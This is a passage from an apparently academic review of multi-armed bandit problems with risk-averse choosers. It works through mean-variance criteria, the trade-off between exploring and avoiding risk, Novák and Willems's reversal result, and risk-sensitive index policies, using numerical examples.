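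The theorem also shows that some arms are redundant. If each arm is a point on a graph of mean against variance, the chooser needs only the arms at the corners of the smallest polygon that contains all the points. A third arm with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.5 would lie halfway between arms 1 and 2, so the chooser could get the same mean and variance per round by alternating between those two.

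Both results hold because a single round has little effect on *x* or *y* when the horizon is long. To a close approximation, playing an arm with mean μ and variance σ² for one round changes expected utility by

(1/n) × (μ ∂u/∂x + ½σ² ∂²u/∂y²)

This expression depends only on the arm's μ and σ². It is linear in μ and σ², so an arm halfway between two others is never better than both.

If one arm has both the highest mean and the lowest variance, a chooser who prefers a high mean and low variance should always play it over a long horizon. The choice is harder when the arm with the higher mean also has the higher variance, as arm 1 does.

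### When to keep to one arm

The answer depends on how much extra average payoff the chooser demands for each extra unit of variance. Chen and colleagues measure this as

r = −½ (∂²u/∂y²)/(∂u/∂x)

*r* may change with the average payoff and the luck so far. Arm 1 offers (3 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 1/3 of a unit of extra mean for each extra unit of variance. Over a long horizon, it is best to specialize in arm 1, which means playing it in every round, if *r* is never above 1/3, and to specialize in arm 2 if *r* is never below 1/3.

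The mean-variance criterion corresponds to u = x − ay², for which *r* always equals the penalty *a*. The chooser should therefore specialize in arm 1 if the penalty is at most 1/3 and in arm 2 if it is higher. At exactly 1/3 both arms score 5/3. Similarly, the ranking of the two commuting routes in the earlier example reversed at a penalty of 1/30 because the second route offered two more minutes on average for 60 more units of variance. For this utility the result is exact at any horizon, because the score is μ − aσ² for the arm played, averaged over the rounds.

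Switching between arms can help here only if the chooser's attitude to risk changes along the way. It does not reduce risk as diversifying does. An investor who puts half a stake in each of two assets halves the size of each asset's swings. Half of arm 1 plus half of arm 2 in every round would have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of only 1.25. Someone who must play one whole arm per round can get the same mean by alternating, but the variance is then 2.5 per round.

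### When luck should change the choice

Suppose now that only downside deviations count, so that u = x − ay² when *y* is negative and u = x otherwise. This is the mean-semivariance criterion. If the penalty is at most 1/3, it is still best to specialize in arm 1. But Chen and colleagues prove that specializing in arm 1 is not optimal when the penalty is above

4(μ₁ − μ₂)/[3(σ₁² − σ₂²)] = 4/9

and that specializing in arm 2 is not optimal when it is below

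2(μ₁ − μ₂)/[σ₂(σ₁ − σ₂)] = 2

For penalties between 4/9 and 2, the chooser therefore has to use both arms. The mean-variance criterion never requires this.

The reason is that past luck changes how much further risk matters, even though it doesn't change the odds of either arm. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 rounds are over and the penalty is 2/3. Another 100 rounds of arm 1 would typically move the sum of deviations by about 20. If the sum is +400, it will almost certainly still be positive at the end and incur no penalty, so the chooser can ignore variance and take arm 1 for its higher mean. If the sum is −400, it will almost certainly end below zero, where the full penalty applies. Arm 2 is then better, because it scores 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 per round and arm 1 scores 3 − 4 × 2/3 = 1/3.

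The proof uses a simple switching rule of this kind, which plays arm 1 while the sum of deviations is zero or above and arm 2 while it is below. The long-run score of this rule is

(μ₁σ₂ + μ₂σ₁ − aσ₁σ₂²)/(σ₁ + σ₂)

At a penalty of 2/3 this comes to 17/9, or 1.89. The same method gives the scores of some other strategies:

| Strategy | Average payoff | Downside variance | Score at a penalty of 2/3 |
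|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 always | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Arm 2 always | 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Alternate, whatever the luck | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Arm 1 after good luck, arm 2 after bad | 2.33 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Arm 2 after good luck, arm 1 after bad | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 |

Alternating between arms without regard to luck is no better than keeping to one arm. The last two strategies in the table both play arm 1 in a third of the rounds on average, yet one is the best in the table and the other the worst. The benefit comes from taking the larger risk when it is least likely to lead to a penalty.

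The simple rule beats both single arms for penalties between 1/2 and 2. The proof extends this range down to 4/9 with a gentler rule that mixes in only a little of arm 2 after bad luck. Chen and colleagues complete the argument for arm 2 in an online appendix.

The theorem doesn't settle whether arm 1 alone is optimal for penalties between 1/3 and 4/9, or whether arm 2 alone is optimal for penalties of 2 or more. These gaps seem to come from the rules used in the proof. With a penalty of 0.4, a chooser who has had very bad luck and has few rounds left should still move from arm 1 to arm 2, because arm 2 then scores 1.6 and arm 1 scores 1.4. Even with a penalty of 5, a chooser who has had extremely good luck can safely move to arm 1 for the last few rounds. So for any penalty above 1/3, using only one arm is not strictly the best strategy, although the gain from switching may be tiny. The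 paper does not identify the best switching rule.

Other attitudes to risk can reverse the direction of the switching. Suppose the chooser pays a fixed penalty if *y* ends up negative, however small the shortfall. Either arm alone ends with a shortfall about half the time, so specializing in arm 2 gives up average payoff for nothing and is never optimal. Arm 1 alone isn't optimal either if the penalty is above 4. The better rule in the proof plays arm 2 after good luck, to protect the lead, and arm 1 after bad luck, to have a chance of catching up. It cuts the chance of a shortfall to one third. With a penalty of 6 it scores 0.33, while arm 1 alone scores 0 and arm 2 alone scores −1. (The penalty comes off the average payoff per round, so over 1,000 rounds a penalty of 6 is equivalent to losing 6,000 units of payoff.)

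A chooser may also switch between arms for reasons unrelated to variance. Someone who wants an average payoff as close to 2.5 as possible should alternate between the two arms, and someone with a target of 2.25 should choose arm 1 in a quarter of the rounds. The utility here depends only on the average, so the arms' variances stop mattering over a long horizon.

### How far the results reach

Except in the mean-variance case, these results guarantee only that a strategy comes as close to the optimum as desired once the horizon is long enough. They don't establish how long that is. Over ten rounds, the arm that occasionally loses 17 has a 90 per cent chance of causing no loss, and its total payoff is distributed very differently from that of ten coin tosses between 1 and 5, so a chooser with only ten rounds would need to know more than the mean and variance.

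Chen and colleagues concede that the utility function is "ad hoc", since nobody has derived it from axioms about rational preference. They defend it as plausible and as a source of new results, and say they know of no alternative derived from such axioms that would give interesting results for their problem. They also consider it a better assumption than the indifference to risk assumed in most work on bandit problems.

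The definition of luck is particularly important because *y* measures each payoff against the mean of the arm played, not the total payoff against its own mean. Suppose a chooser plays arm 1 whenever the total so far is below 2.9 per round and arm 2 whenever it is above. Over 10,000 rounds the total averages about 29,000, with a standard deviation of about 20. Arm 1 alone averages 30,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and arm 2 alone averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The rule gives up about 3 per cent of arm 1's average payoff and removes most of the spread. The sum of deviations barely reflects this reduction. Its standard deviation is still about 190, because bad luck stays in that sum even after later choices have made up for it in the total.

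Someone who penalized the variance of the total payoff would therefore have good reason to switch between arms, even though specialization is optimal in the mean-variance version of the model. Someone with an exponential utility of the total payoff would still specialize at any horizon. For that person, as in Samuelson's bet, past results never change how attractive the next gamble is.

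## When information decides, when risk decides, and whether to study them together

When the odds are unknown, past results can affect the choices of someone with an exponential utility of the total payoff, but only by showing that the next gamble is better or worse than it looked. This makes exponential utility convenient for comparing the two trade-offs, because if extra rounds change such a person's first choice, the reason must be information.

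### One trial worked through

Suppose a safe arm pays 0 in every round. A new arm pays either +1 in every round or −1 in every round, and the chooser assigns a probability of 0.2 to the +1 case. One trial reveals which kind of arm it is, and the chooser can then keep it or go back to the safe arm. Including the trial, *n* rounds remain.

A good arm earns *n* in total, while a bad one loses only 1, because the chooser drops it after the trial. For someone indifferent to risk, the trial is therefore worthwhile if 0.2n − 0.8 is above zero, which requires more than 4 rounds. The trial round loses 0.6 on average, and each later round gains 0.2. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes exploration as this kind of investment, with information as an asset that yields a dividend. Its formula is for a chooser who discounts an endless series of rounds. With these payoffs, the formula makes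 the trial worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, the endless series has the same total weight as four undiscounted rounds.

Now let the chooser's utility be −exp(−a × total payoff), where *a* measures risk aversion. To avoid tossing a fair coin for a gain or loss of 1, this person would pay about 0.05 if *a* is 0.1 and about 0.15 if *a* is 0.3. Staying with the safe arm gives a utility of −1, so the trial is worthwhile if

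0.2 exp(−an) + 0.8 exp(a) < 1

At *a* = 0.1 this takes 6 rounds, and at *a* = 0.2 it takes 11. At *a* = 0.3 no number of rounds is enough. A longer horizon shrinks only the first term, so the condition can hold only if 0.8 exp(*a*) is below 1, which requires *a* to be below −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. This limit exists because even an unlimited gain would raise the utility only from −1 to its ceiling of 0, and the chance of that gain is one in five.

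The result changes if the chooser applies the same utility function to each round's payoff and adds up the results. Each good round then adds 1 − exp(−a) compared with the safe arm, and a bad trial subtracts exp(a) times as much. The condition becomes

n > 4 exp(a)

which a long enough horizon always satisfies.

| Risk aversion *a* | Rounds needed, utility of the total | Rounds needed, utility of each round |
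|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.22 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.3 | no number is enough | 6 |
| 1 | no number is enough | 11 |

### What tips the balance

The two right-hand columns differ in whether utility is applied to the total payoff or to each round's payoff and then added up. Chen and colleagues argue that the total is what matters for clicks or dollars, since a dollar earned in one round is a perfect substitute for a dollar earned in another. Adding up separate utilities treats payoffs as imperfect substitutes, which suits meals better than money, because a feast next week does little for someone who is hungry today. The choice of method can matter more than the degree of risk aversion. At a = 0.3, the new arm is worth trying with six rounds left under one method and never worth trying under the other.

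The finding that no horizon is long enough also depends on the ceiling. Logarithmic utility of final wealth has no ceiling, so some horizon always justifies the trial, as long as a loss wouldn't take everything. How long that horizon must be depends on how large the possible loss is compared with what the person owns. Someone who starts with a wealth of 10 needs 6 rounds, and someone who starts with 2 needs 31.

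The size of the loss matters under exponential utility too. If a bad trial loses L instead of 1, the trial can be worthwhile only if a × L is below 0.223. Someone with a = 0.1 would therefore never risk a loss of 3, whereas someone indifferent to risk would need 13 rounds to make the trial worthwhile. Having to stay with the new arm for three rounds has the same effect, because a bad arm then loses 3 in total. Reducing the scale of a trial can therefore make it worthwhile. Someone with a = 0.3 would never make the full-scale trial, but if they can play the first round for a gain or loss of 0.5 and still learn whether the arm is good, they should do so if four rounds remain.

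If the chooser can't go back, they can't use what the trial reveals. The new arm then loses 0.6 per round on average, and nobody who is averse or indifferent to risk should take it. With better odds, a longer horizon can lead a risk-averse person to refuse the arm. Suppose the new arm is good with probability 0.6 and the decision is still final. Someone indifferent to risk accepts it at any horizon, but someone with a = 0.1 accepts it for up to four rounds and refuses it for five or more, because each extra round adds to what they could lose. If they can go back, the same person should try the arm however many rounds remain.

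An uncertain horizon is also a risk, because the chooser may find a good arm and then have almost no time to use it, while the loss from trying a bad arm is the same whenever the game ends. Suppose the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round. Someone indifferent to risk will explore only if the game lasts more than 4 rounds on average, just as with a fixed horizon. At a = 0.1 the average has to be above 6.9 rounds, and at a = 0.2 about 35, compared with 11 for a fixed horizon.

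### When the chosen arm will be used only once

In the one-trial example, the chooser learns by risking a loss. In other problems, the chooser has little to lose during the trials, and all the risk comes with the final choice. Yekkehkhany, Arian and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits*, give the example of a doctor who can compare treatments by simulation or in mice but treats the patient only once. They argue that the arm with the highest mean need not be the right target in such cases.

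Their main example has two arms. The first pays close to 3. The second pays close to 1 with a probability of about 0.6 and close to 8 otherwise, for a mean of about 3.8. In a single use, the first arm is therefore likely to pay more than the second, although its mean is lower. Yekkehkhany and colleagues recommend choosing the arm that is most likely to pay the most. After N trials of each of K arms, this arm is the one their method selects with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided that

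N ≥ 2 ln(2K/ε)/Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the best arm's probability of paying the most and the next best arm's. In the example Δ is about 0.2, so 220 trials of each arm are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

The recommendation can reverse if the chosen arm will be used even twice. The first arm then pays about 6 in total, while the second pays about 2, 9 or 16 and has a 64 per cent chance of paying more than the first. Yekkehkhany and colleagues note that as the number of uses grows without limit, the law of averages makes the arm with the highest mean the target again.

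One advantage of their criterion is that it doesn't require setting a penalty for risk. To show how a mean-variance penalty can go wrong, they compare an arm whose mean and variance are both 10 with one whose mean and variance are both 1. Even if the first arm always pays more, a chooser who puts enough weight on variance will pick the second.

But the criterion doesn't account for how much each arm pays, so it's a poor measure of risk aversion. Suppose one arm pays 3 for certain and another pays 4 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. The criterion favors the second arm because it is more likely to pay the most, even though it loses 37.6 on average. Samuelson's objection to judging a bet only by the chance of coming out ahead also applies here. Under expected utility, the choice in the main example depends on how risk-averse the person is. For a single use, someone with exponential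 utility should take the steady arm at a = 0.2 but the other arm at a = 0.1.

Having a fixed number of trials before one final choice also changes how to explore, even for someone indifferent to risk. According to *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026), the Gittins index is no longer optimal in this setting. The exact calculation has to consider all the arms together, and in general it grows exponentially with their number.

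### A joint model and its odd advice

Few researchers have combined learning with risk aversion in exact models. An early example is McCardle and Winkler's *Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion* (1992). As Chen and colleagues describe the model, someone bets repeatedly on a coin of unknown bias, sees every toss and decides each time how much to stake on heads. McCardle and Winkler were troubled to find that, under some risk-averse utility functions that seem reasonable, the optimal first bet is "highly risk-taking and counterintuitive". They traced this to what the first result suggests about later bets. Winning even a small bet on heads suggests that later bets on heads will also do well, and losing suggests the opposite, so the value of the first result jumps at the point where a loss becomes a gain.

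A simpler coin shows how such news can make a cautious person bold. Suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and a person with a wealth of 100 can bet any part of it on heads at even money. The person's utility is the square root of final wealth. If there is only one toss, the bet is fair and the person stakes nothing. If four more tosses follow, the person should stake about 88 on the first one. If the coin has two heads, every dollar the person has after the first toss will double four times, so it makes sense to have more dollars in that case and fewer in the other. Even if the chance of two heads were only 0.3, the best stake would be about 49.

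The large bet reveals nothing extra, since the person sees the toss whatever they bet. It is neither exploration nor a taste for risk, so separate theories of the two would not account for it. The best bet also depends heavily on the utility function. With equal odds, a person with logarithmic utility should stake nothing on the first toss, however many follow. With utility −1/w, where *w* is final wealth, the person would stake 60 on tails if the first toss allowed it.

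McCardle and Winkler accept that expected utility theory can in principle handle a "grand world" that includes every future opportunity, but they worry that a real decision-maker may not be able to build such a model or assess the utility function it needs. According to Chen and colleagues, McCardle and Winkler call for simpler rules that account for some but not all future opportunities, without proposing any. The odd advice alone is weak evidence for such rules, since a person who finds the stake of 88 absurd in the two-headed coin example may have overlooked the four doublings. The sensitivity to the utility function is a better reason, because few people could say whether their own utility is closer to a square root or a logarithm.

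### The case for separating them

Chen and colleagues also think these problems are too complex to solve in full. They describe bandit problems as notoriously hard to solve analytically when the chooser isn't indifferent to risk. They therefore leave out learning and assume a long horizon, a simplification they think a real decision-maker might also adopt. This lets them derive clear results, such as that only means and variances matter in the limit.

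Some of those results might not hold once learning is included. In the one-trial example, a single loss becomes negligible in both parts of their utility function as the horizon grows, whether the chooser divides it by *n* or by √*n*, while the chance of a good arm raises the expected average payoff by 0.2. A long enough horizon therefore always justifies the trial if the chooser prefers a higher average, however risk-averse the chooser is, so taking the horizon to be long favours information over risk by assumption. Exponential utility of the total gives the opposite result when *a* is above 0.223.

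In a stronger form of separation, an adviser works out the two considerations independently and adds them up. In the one-trial example, the adviser first values the later rounds as if the chooser were indifferent to risk, at 0.2 each. The adviser then finds the sure loss that is as bad as the trial round's own gamble, which is about 0.66 at a = 0.2 and 0.68 at a = 0.3. By this method, the trial is worthwhile in both cases if at least five rounds are left. In fact, it requires at least 11 rounds at a = 0.2 and is never worthwhile at a = 0.3. The method fails because the benefit of information is itself a gamble that yields nothing four times out of five.

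This test means that the two sets of results can't simply be added together when someone faces both trade-offs at once. It doesn't count against studying known odds first, as Chen and colleagues do.

### The case for studying them together

The joint problem isn't always intractable. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, show that a simple priority rule remains optimal when the chooser has an exponential utility of the total payoff. They represent each arm as moving between a finite number of states, which can stand for what the chooser has learned so far. A fixed ranking covers all the states of all the arms, and the chooser always plays the arm whose current state ranks highest. The proof relies on the identity

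−exp(−a(x + y)) = exp(−ax) × (−exp(−ay))

Past winnings *x* only multiply the utility of what is still to come, so they never change which choice is best. Other utility functions lack this property. In the model, the game ends at random, which is equivalent to discounting for someone indifferent to risk.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, combine exploration with an aversion to unknown odds. Their motivation is an apparent contradiction between the optimism of upper confidence rules and the preference for more certain outcomes in classical utility theory. They prove that a separate index for each arm still gives optimal choices if the arms are independent and optimality is defined somewhat more loosely. In their numerical example, the rule is optimistic in some circumstances and pessimistic in others.

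The looser definition is a concession. Cohen and Treetanthiploet explain why an earlier index, by Caro and Gupta, isn't optimal for several arms when the chooser plans for the worst case. In that case, an imagined adversary picks the least favourable odds for each arm. The adversary's best choice for one arm may depend on the state of the others, so the arms can no longer be treated as separate problems.

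Risk aversion can also change what the chooser has to learn, so tractability is only part of the argument. Maximizing expected payoff requires finding the arm with the highest mean, whereas Yekkehkhany and colleagues' criterion requires comparing whole distributions. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) found that for many measures of risk the best policy is a mixture of arms. The chooser then has to learn the right proportions, which even a perfect method for finding the highest mean wouldn't supply.

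Economists who study central banks have met the same problem. A bank that is unsure how interest rates affect inflation has a reason to move cautiously, because a large change would magnify any mistake. It also has a reason to experiment, because it could learn from the economy's response. In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, Wieland analyses a model with both motives. Without learning, the model includes only the motive for caution and gives an incomplete account of the best policy. In *Learning by Doing and the Value of Experimentation*, Wieland (1997) notes that earlier research typically kept to cases where estimation and control can be treated separately. When experimentation matters, the best policy has no analytical solution, so Wieland computed it numerically.

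Caution also cannot be applied as a single adjustment at the end. *Robustness and US Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008) considers a policymaker with two models of the economy, one in which policy can exploit a trade-off between inflation and unemployment and one in which it cannot. The policymaker may fear that the models are wrong, or that the probabilities assigned to them are wrong. Cogley and colleagues find that guarding against the first error affects policy differently from guarding against the second.

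Studying information and risk together matters most when researchers want to infer motives from choices. Suppose three people face the one-trial problem with eight rounds left, and all of them stay with the safe arm. The first is risk-averse, with a = 0.2. The other two are indifferent to risk, but the second thinks the new arm has only a 0.1 chance of being good, and the third accepts the stated probability of 0.2 but discounts each round by a factor of 0.78. With eleven rounds left, all three would try the new arm. A researcher who assumes indifference to risk will mistake the first person for a pessimist or an impatient person. One who assumes that everyone accepts the stated odds and doesn't discount will mistake the other two for risk-averse people.

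A researcher could also use the joint model to tell the three people apart. If the researcher doubles every payoff, the second and third people will make the same choices as before. The first will refuse the new arm at every horizon, because doubling the payoffs has the same effect as raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.4. To distinguish the second person from the third, the researcher could give them convincing evidence that the chance of a good arm is 0.2. With eight rounds left, the second person would then try the new arm and the third would still refuse.

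## Whether greater risk aversion means less exploration

The risk-averse person in the last example explores less than someone with the same beliefs who is indifferent to risk. *Risk aversion in expected intertemporal discounted utilities bandit problems* (Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma, 2009) reached the same conclusion more generally for a choice between a safe arm and a risky one. The more concave a person's utility function, the more likely the person is to choose the safe arm.

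Novák and Willems (2018) found an exception in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*. In their model, a more risk-averse person sometimes tries the unfamiliar arm when a less risk-averse person would refuse. The later version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, coauthored with Godfrey Keller, reports the same result. Their explanation is that trying the unfamiliar arm produces information and so reduces the risk the person faces later. The result is correct, but a simple check counts against the explanation.

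### The cutoff belief

Both arms in the model pay lump sums at random moments. The safe arm pays *s* an average of once per unit of time, and the chooser knows this. The risky arm is either good or bad. A good one pays *h* an average of L times per unit of time, and a bad one never pays. The chooser discounts the future at rate *r* and adds up the utilities of the separate payments, with u(0) = 0. A good risky arm is better than the safe arm, so Lu(h) is greater than u(s).

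Let *p* be the chooser's probability that the risky arm is good. A single payment proves that it is. As long as no payment comes, *p* falls at the rate Lp(1 − p), until the chooser gives up and moves to the safe arm for ever. The cutoff belief is the value of *p* at which one more moment with the risky arm is just worth its cost. Per unit of time, the comparison is as follows:

1. The safe arm gives a utility of u(s).
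2. The risky arm gives pLu(h) on average.
3. Payments that prove the arm good arrive at the rate pL. After such a payment the chooser keeps the arm and gains Lu(h) − u(s) per unit of time for ever, which is worth [Lu(h) − u(s)]/r at a discount rate of *r*.

The cutoff makes the first item equal to the sum of the other two:

u(s) = pLu(h) + pL[Lu(h) − u(s)]/r

Solving for *p* gives

p\* = (r/L)u(s) / [(r + L)u(h) − u(s)]

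which is a shorter form of Novák and Willems's own formula. The table uses s = 1 and r = 1 to compare a person who is indifferent to risk, with u(x) = x, and a risk-averse person, with u(x) = √x. The last column gives the time each would spend on the risky arm before giving up, if they began with p = 0.5 and it never paid.

| Risky arm, if good | Utility | Cutoff belief | Time before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
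| Pays 4, once per unit of time | x | 0.143 | 1.79 |
| Pays 4, once per unit of time | √x | 0.333 | 0.69 |
| Pays 0.25, ten times per unit of time | x | 0.057 | 0.28 |
| Pays 0.25, ten times per unit of time | √x | 0.022 | 0.38 |

The risk-averse person gives up first when payments are large and rare, as one would expect from Chancelier and colleagues, but experiments for longer when payments are small and frequent.

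Novák and Willems prove that the order of the cutoffs depends only on how *h* compares with *s*. If one utility function is a concave transformation of another, the ratio of the first to the second falls as the payment grows. The more risk-averse person therefore has the higher cutoff when *h* is above *s*, the lower cutoff when *h* is below *s*, and the same cutoff when they are equal. The same holds for a team whose members share their results. In a team of two, the cutoffs in the last two rows fall to 0.031 and 0.012.

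### Taking the learning away

Novák and Willems's explanation relies on the speed of learning. Small payments can make the risky arm worthwhile only if they come often, and when they do, a person soon learns whether the arm is good. Novák and Willems argue that learning this quickly reduces risk, which a risk-averse person particularly likes.

If that were the cause, the reversal should disappear when the person can't learn. Suppose the person has to choose on present beliefs and can never use the results. The risky arm is then better if pLu(h) exceeds u(s), so the cutoff is

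q = u(s)/(Lu(h))

For the large, rare payments, this is 0.25 for the risk-neutral person and 0.50 for the risk-averse person. For the small, frequent payments, it is 0.40 and 0.20, respectively. The order reverses even though nobody learns anything, and it reverses under the same condition, that *h* is below *s*.

The two cutoffs are also closely related. Substituting *q* into the formula for p\* gives

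p\* = rq/[r + L(1 − q)]

The utility function affects p\* only through *q*, and p\* rises whenever *q* does. Learning therefore makes everyone more willing to try the risky arm, but it cannot change which of two people is more willing. *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) proves that, in a broad class of continuous-time bandit problems, the best achievable payoff is the expected payoff without information plus an option value from experimenting. In Novák and Willems's model, the reversal comes from the expected payoff without information.

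Learning widens the gap between the two people's cutoffs. With small, frequent payments, the risk-averse person's cutoff is half the other person's when neither can learn and about two fifths of it when both can. Compared with the safe arm, a good arm is worth more to the risk-averse person, so finding one is worth more too. The risk-averse person facing payments of 0.25 and 1 makes the same choices as someone indifferent to risk who faces their square roots, 0.5 and 1. Since the second person has no interest in reducing risk, the extra value of finding a good arm doesn't come from a wish to reduce it.

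Fast information is not enough to cause the reversal either. If a good arm pays 4 ten times per unit of time, a person can identify it just as quickly as one that pays 0.25 ten times. With the arm that pays 4, the cutoffs are 0.002 for the person indifferent to risk and 0.005 for the risk-averse person, which is the usual order. Novák and Willems suggest that the reversal is likely in the software that websites use to choose advertisements, because information arrives so often there. But under their theorem, the reversal also requires the new advertisement to bring in less per payment than the old one.

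### Why small payments matter

The reversal comes from applying the utility function to each payment separately. With square-root utility, one payment of 1 has a utility of 1, while four payments of 0.25 have 0.5 each, or 2 in total. Novák and Willems describe this preference for frequent, modest payments, but treat it as working together with the reduction in risk.

The preference makes some sense even for someone who cares only about the total. Payments of 1 that arrive on average once per unit of time give a total with a variance of 1 per unit of time. Payments of 0.25 that arrive four times as often give the same mean but a variance of only 0.25. The "safe" arm in this model is safe only because the chooser knows its odds, and it can have more spread than a good "risky" arm.

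Adding up separate utilities ignores a different risk, though, which is that a bad arm pays nothing and the chooser loses all those small payments together. Suppose someone has to stay with one arm for one unit of time, and a good risky arm again pays 0.25 ten times on average. A person who is indifferent to risk needs a *p* of at least 0.40 to take the risky arm. Someone with exponential utility and a risk aversion *a* of 1 needs only 0.29 if they apply the utility to each payment, but 0.53 if they apply it to the total. The same risk aversion therefore makes the person more willing to take the risky arm when they value each payment separately, and less willing when they value the total.

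The theorem is still correct for a chooser who values payments separately, as people may do with meals, but these points affect what it implies for research on risk attitudes. Novák and Willems warn that someone who infers these attitudes from choices may get even the direction wrong, and their model supports this warning when the unfamiliar option pays small sums often. They extend the warning to the television game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which a contestant opens suitcases to reveal the prizes inside, and after each round either accepts a cash offer or plays on. The contestant receives only one payment, at the end, so a preference for many small payments can't influence the choice and cause this reversal. Estimates from the show may still be biased for other reasons.

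### How the two papers fit together

Novák and Willems reconcile their result with the earlier one. As they read it, the main theorem of Chancelier and colleagues restricts the payoffs so that it covers only the case where *h* is above *s*, and in that case the two papers agree.

This restriction is easy to miss in a model with separate rounds. Suppose the safe arm pays *s* for certain in every round and a good risky arm pays *h* with some probability and otherwise nothing. The risky arm pays at most once per round, so it can beat the safe arm only if *h* is larger than *s*. In continuous time, a good risky arm can pay several times while the chooser waits for one payment from the safe arm, so it can be the better arm even if each of its payments is smaller.

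The intuition that greater risk aversion means less exploration is reliable when the familiar arm pays a sure amount. If a risk-averse person prefers the risky arm's gamble to that amount, everyone less risk-averse does too. This may not hold when the familiar arm is also a gamble.

### When exploring does reduce risk

Information can make a more risk-averse person explore more, but this requires a different model. Suppose a familiar arm pays 0 or 2 with equal probability in every round. A new arm is equally likely to pay exactly 1 in every round or nothing in every round, and one trial reveals which. Someone indifferent to risk should never try the new arm, because the trial pays 0.5 less on average than the familiar arm, and even a good new arm pays no more on average than the familiar one.

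A risk-averse person has something to gain, because a good new arm would remove the spread from all later rounds. With utility −exp(−a × total payoff), the trial is worthwhile if

½ exp(−an) + ½kⁿ⁻¹ < kⁿ, where k = ½[1 + exp(−2a)]

Here *n* is the number of rounds left, including the trial, and *k* is the factor by which one round of the familiar arm multiplies expected utility.

| Risk aversion *a* | Rounds needed |
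|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |

In this example, a more risk-averse person needs fewer rounds to justify exploring. This depends on learning, because someone who couldn't return to the familiar arm after a bad trial would refuse the new one at any horizon and any degree of risk aversion. Novák and Willems describe this effect of risk aversion in words, but it requires utility to depend on the total payoff and the familiar arm to have some spread that the new one can remove.

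The one-trial example in the previous section gave the opposite result with the same type of utility function. In that example, the familiar arm always returned 0, so exploring could only add risk.

### Why exponential utility lets the arms be ranked separately

These examples have a single unknown arm. With several unknown arms, a fixed priority ranking still gives the best choices under exponential utility. Eric Denardo, Haechurl Park and Uriel Rothblum proved this in *Risk-Sensitive and Risk-Neutral Multiarmed Bandits* (2007) by comparing arms in pairs, whereas the Gittins index involves searching for the best time to stop.

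The method needs two numbers for each state of an arm. The game may end after any play, and *x* is the payoff from the play:

- E is the average of exp(−ax), counting only the cases in which the game ends.
- A is the average of exp(−ax), counting only the cases in which the game continues. Denardo, Park and Rothblum call it the amplification, because it multiplies the utility of everything that follows.

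Suppose the chooser plays arm 1, then arm 2, and then continues in some way that has utility V. The expected utility is

−E₁ − A₁E₂ + A₁A₂V

Playing arm 2 first gives

−E₂ − A₂E₁ + A₂A₁V

The last terms are identical, so they drop out of the comparison. Whatever the chooser plans to do afterwards, and however many other arms there are, arm 1 should come first if

(1 − A₁)/E₁ > (1 − A₂)/E₂

Each side depends on only one arm, which is why the chooser can give each arm its own score. (Denardo and colleagues, in their later paper, print this ratio with the opposite sign for risk-averse choosers, which would reverse the ranking.)

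For example, suppose the game ends after each play with probability 0.1. One arm always pays 1, and another pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. At a = 0.1, the steady arm scores 2.05 and the gamble scores 2.49, so the gamble comes first. At a = 0.5, the steady arm comes first, with a score of 7.49 against 7.35.

Those two arms never change. When the chooser is still learning about an arm, its state changes with each play, and playing it in a poor state may lead to a good one. The method therefore starts with the state that beats all the others. It is optimal to play an arm whenever it is in that state, so the method includes the effect of doing so in the numbers for the arm's other states. It then removes the top state from the list and repeats the comparison.

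This takes little computation. The later paper shows that the main step requires about (2/3)*n*³ arithmetic operations for an arm with *n* states. For ten arms with 100 states each, the whole calculation takes fewer than 7 million operations, although the arms have 10²⁰ joint states.

The cancellation fails with most other utility functions. Someone with utility −1/w accepts Samuelson's bet only above a certain wealth, so a win on a third arm could change which of the first two they prefer. A score calculated from one arm alone doesn't include this effect.

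Other measures of risk cause a similar problem. Malekipirbazari and Çavuş (2021), in *Risk-Averse Allocation Indices for Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoided utility functions because people find it hard to specify their own. Their chooser instead evaluates each round's prospects with a risk measure, such as a mixture of the average and the CVaR. Under such measures, the risk of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the separate risks, so an index for each arm doesn't always give the optimal choice. The index they designed, which is similar in form to the Gittins index, still gave optimal or nearly optimal results in their numerical tests.

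### Aversion to unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion gives a person another reason to avoid an unfamiliar arm. In the one-trial example, suppose the chooser knows only that the chance of a good arm is between 0.1 and 0.3, and plans as if it were 0.1. The trial then needs a horizon of 10 rounds to be worthwhile, compared with 5 for someone who is sure that the chance is 0.2. A long enough horizon still justifies the trial, unlike under strong risk aversion, because this person is only pessimistic about the odds and doesn't mind the spread in total reward.

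Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, derived the exact size of such an effect in a model where doubt never goes away. A safe arm yields payoffs at a known rate. Another arm has either a high or a low rate, which the chooser can learn only from noisy payoffs. The chooser assigns an ordinary probability *p* to the high rate but doesn't fully trust the assumed distribution of the noise. To guard against error, the chooser imagines an opponent who can shift the noise downwards, at a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. A parameter α sets the penalty, and a small α means strong ambiguity aversion.

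The opponent's best shift has two effects on the chooser. It lowers current payoffs, but it also makes any given payoff stronger evidence of a high rate, since the arm achieved it despite worse noise. In the solution, the chooser acts as if playing the unknown arm carried a fixed cost of

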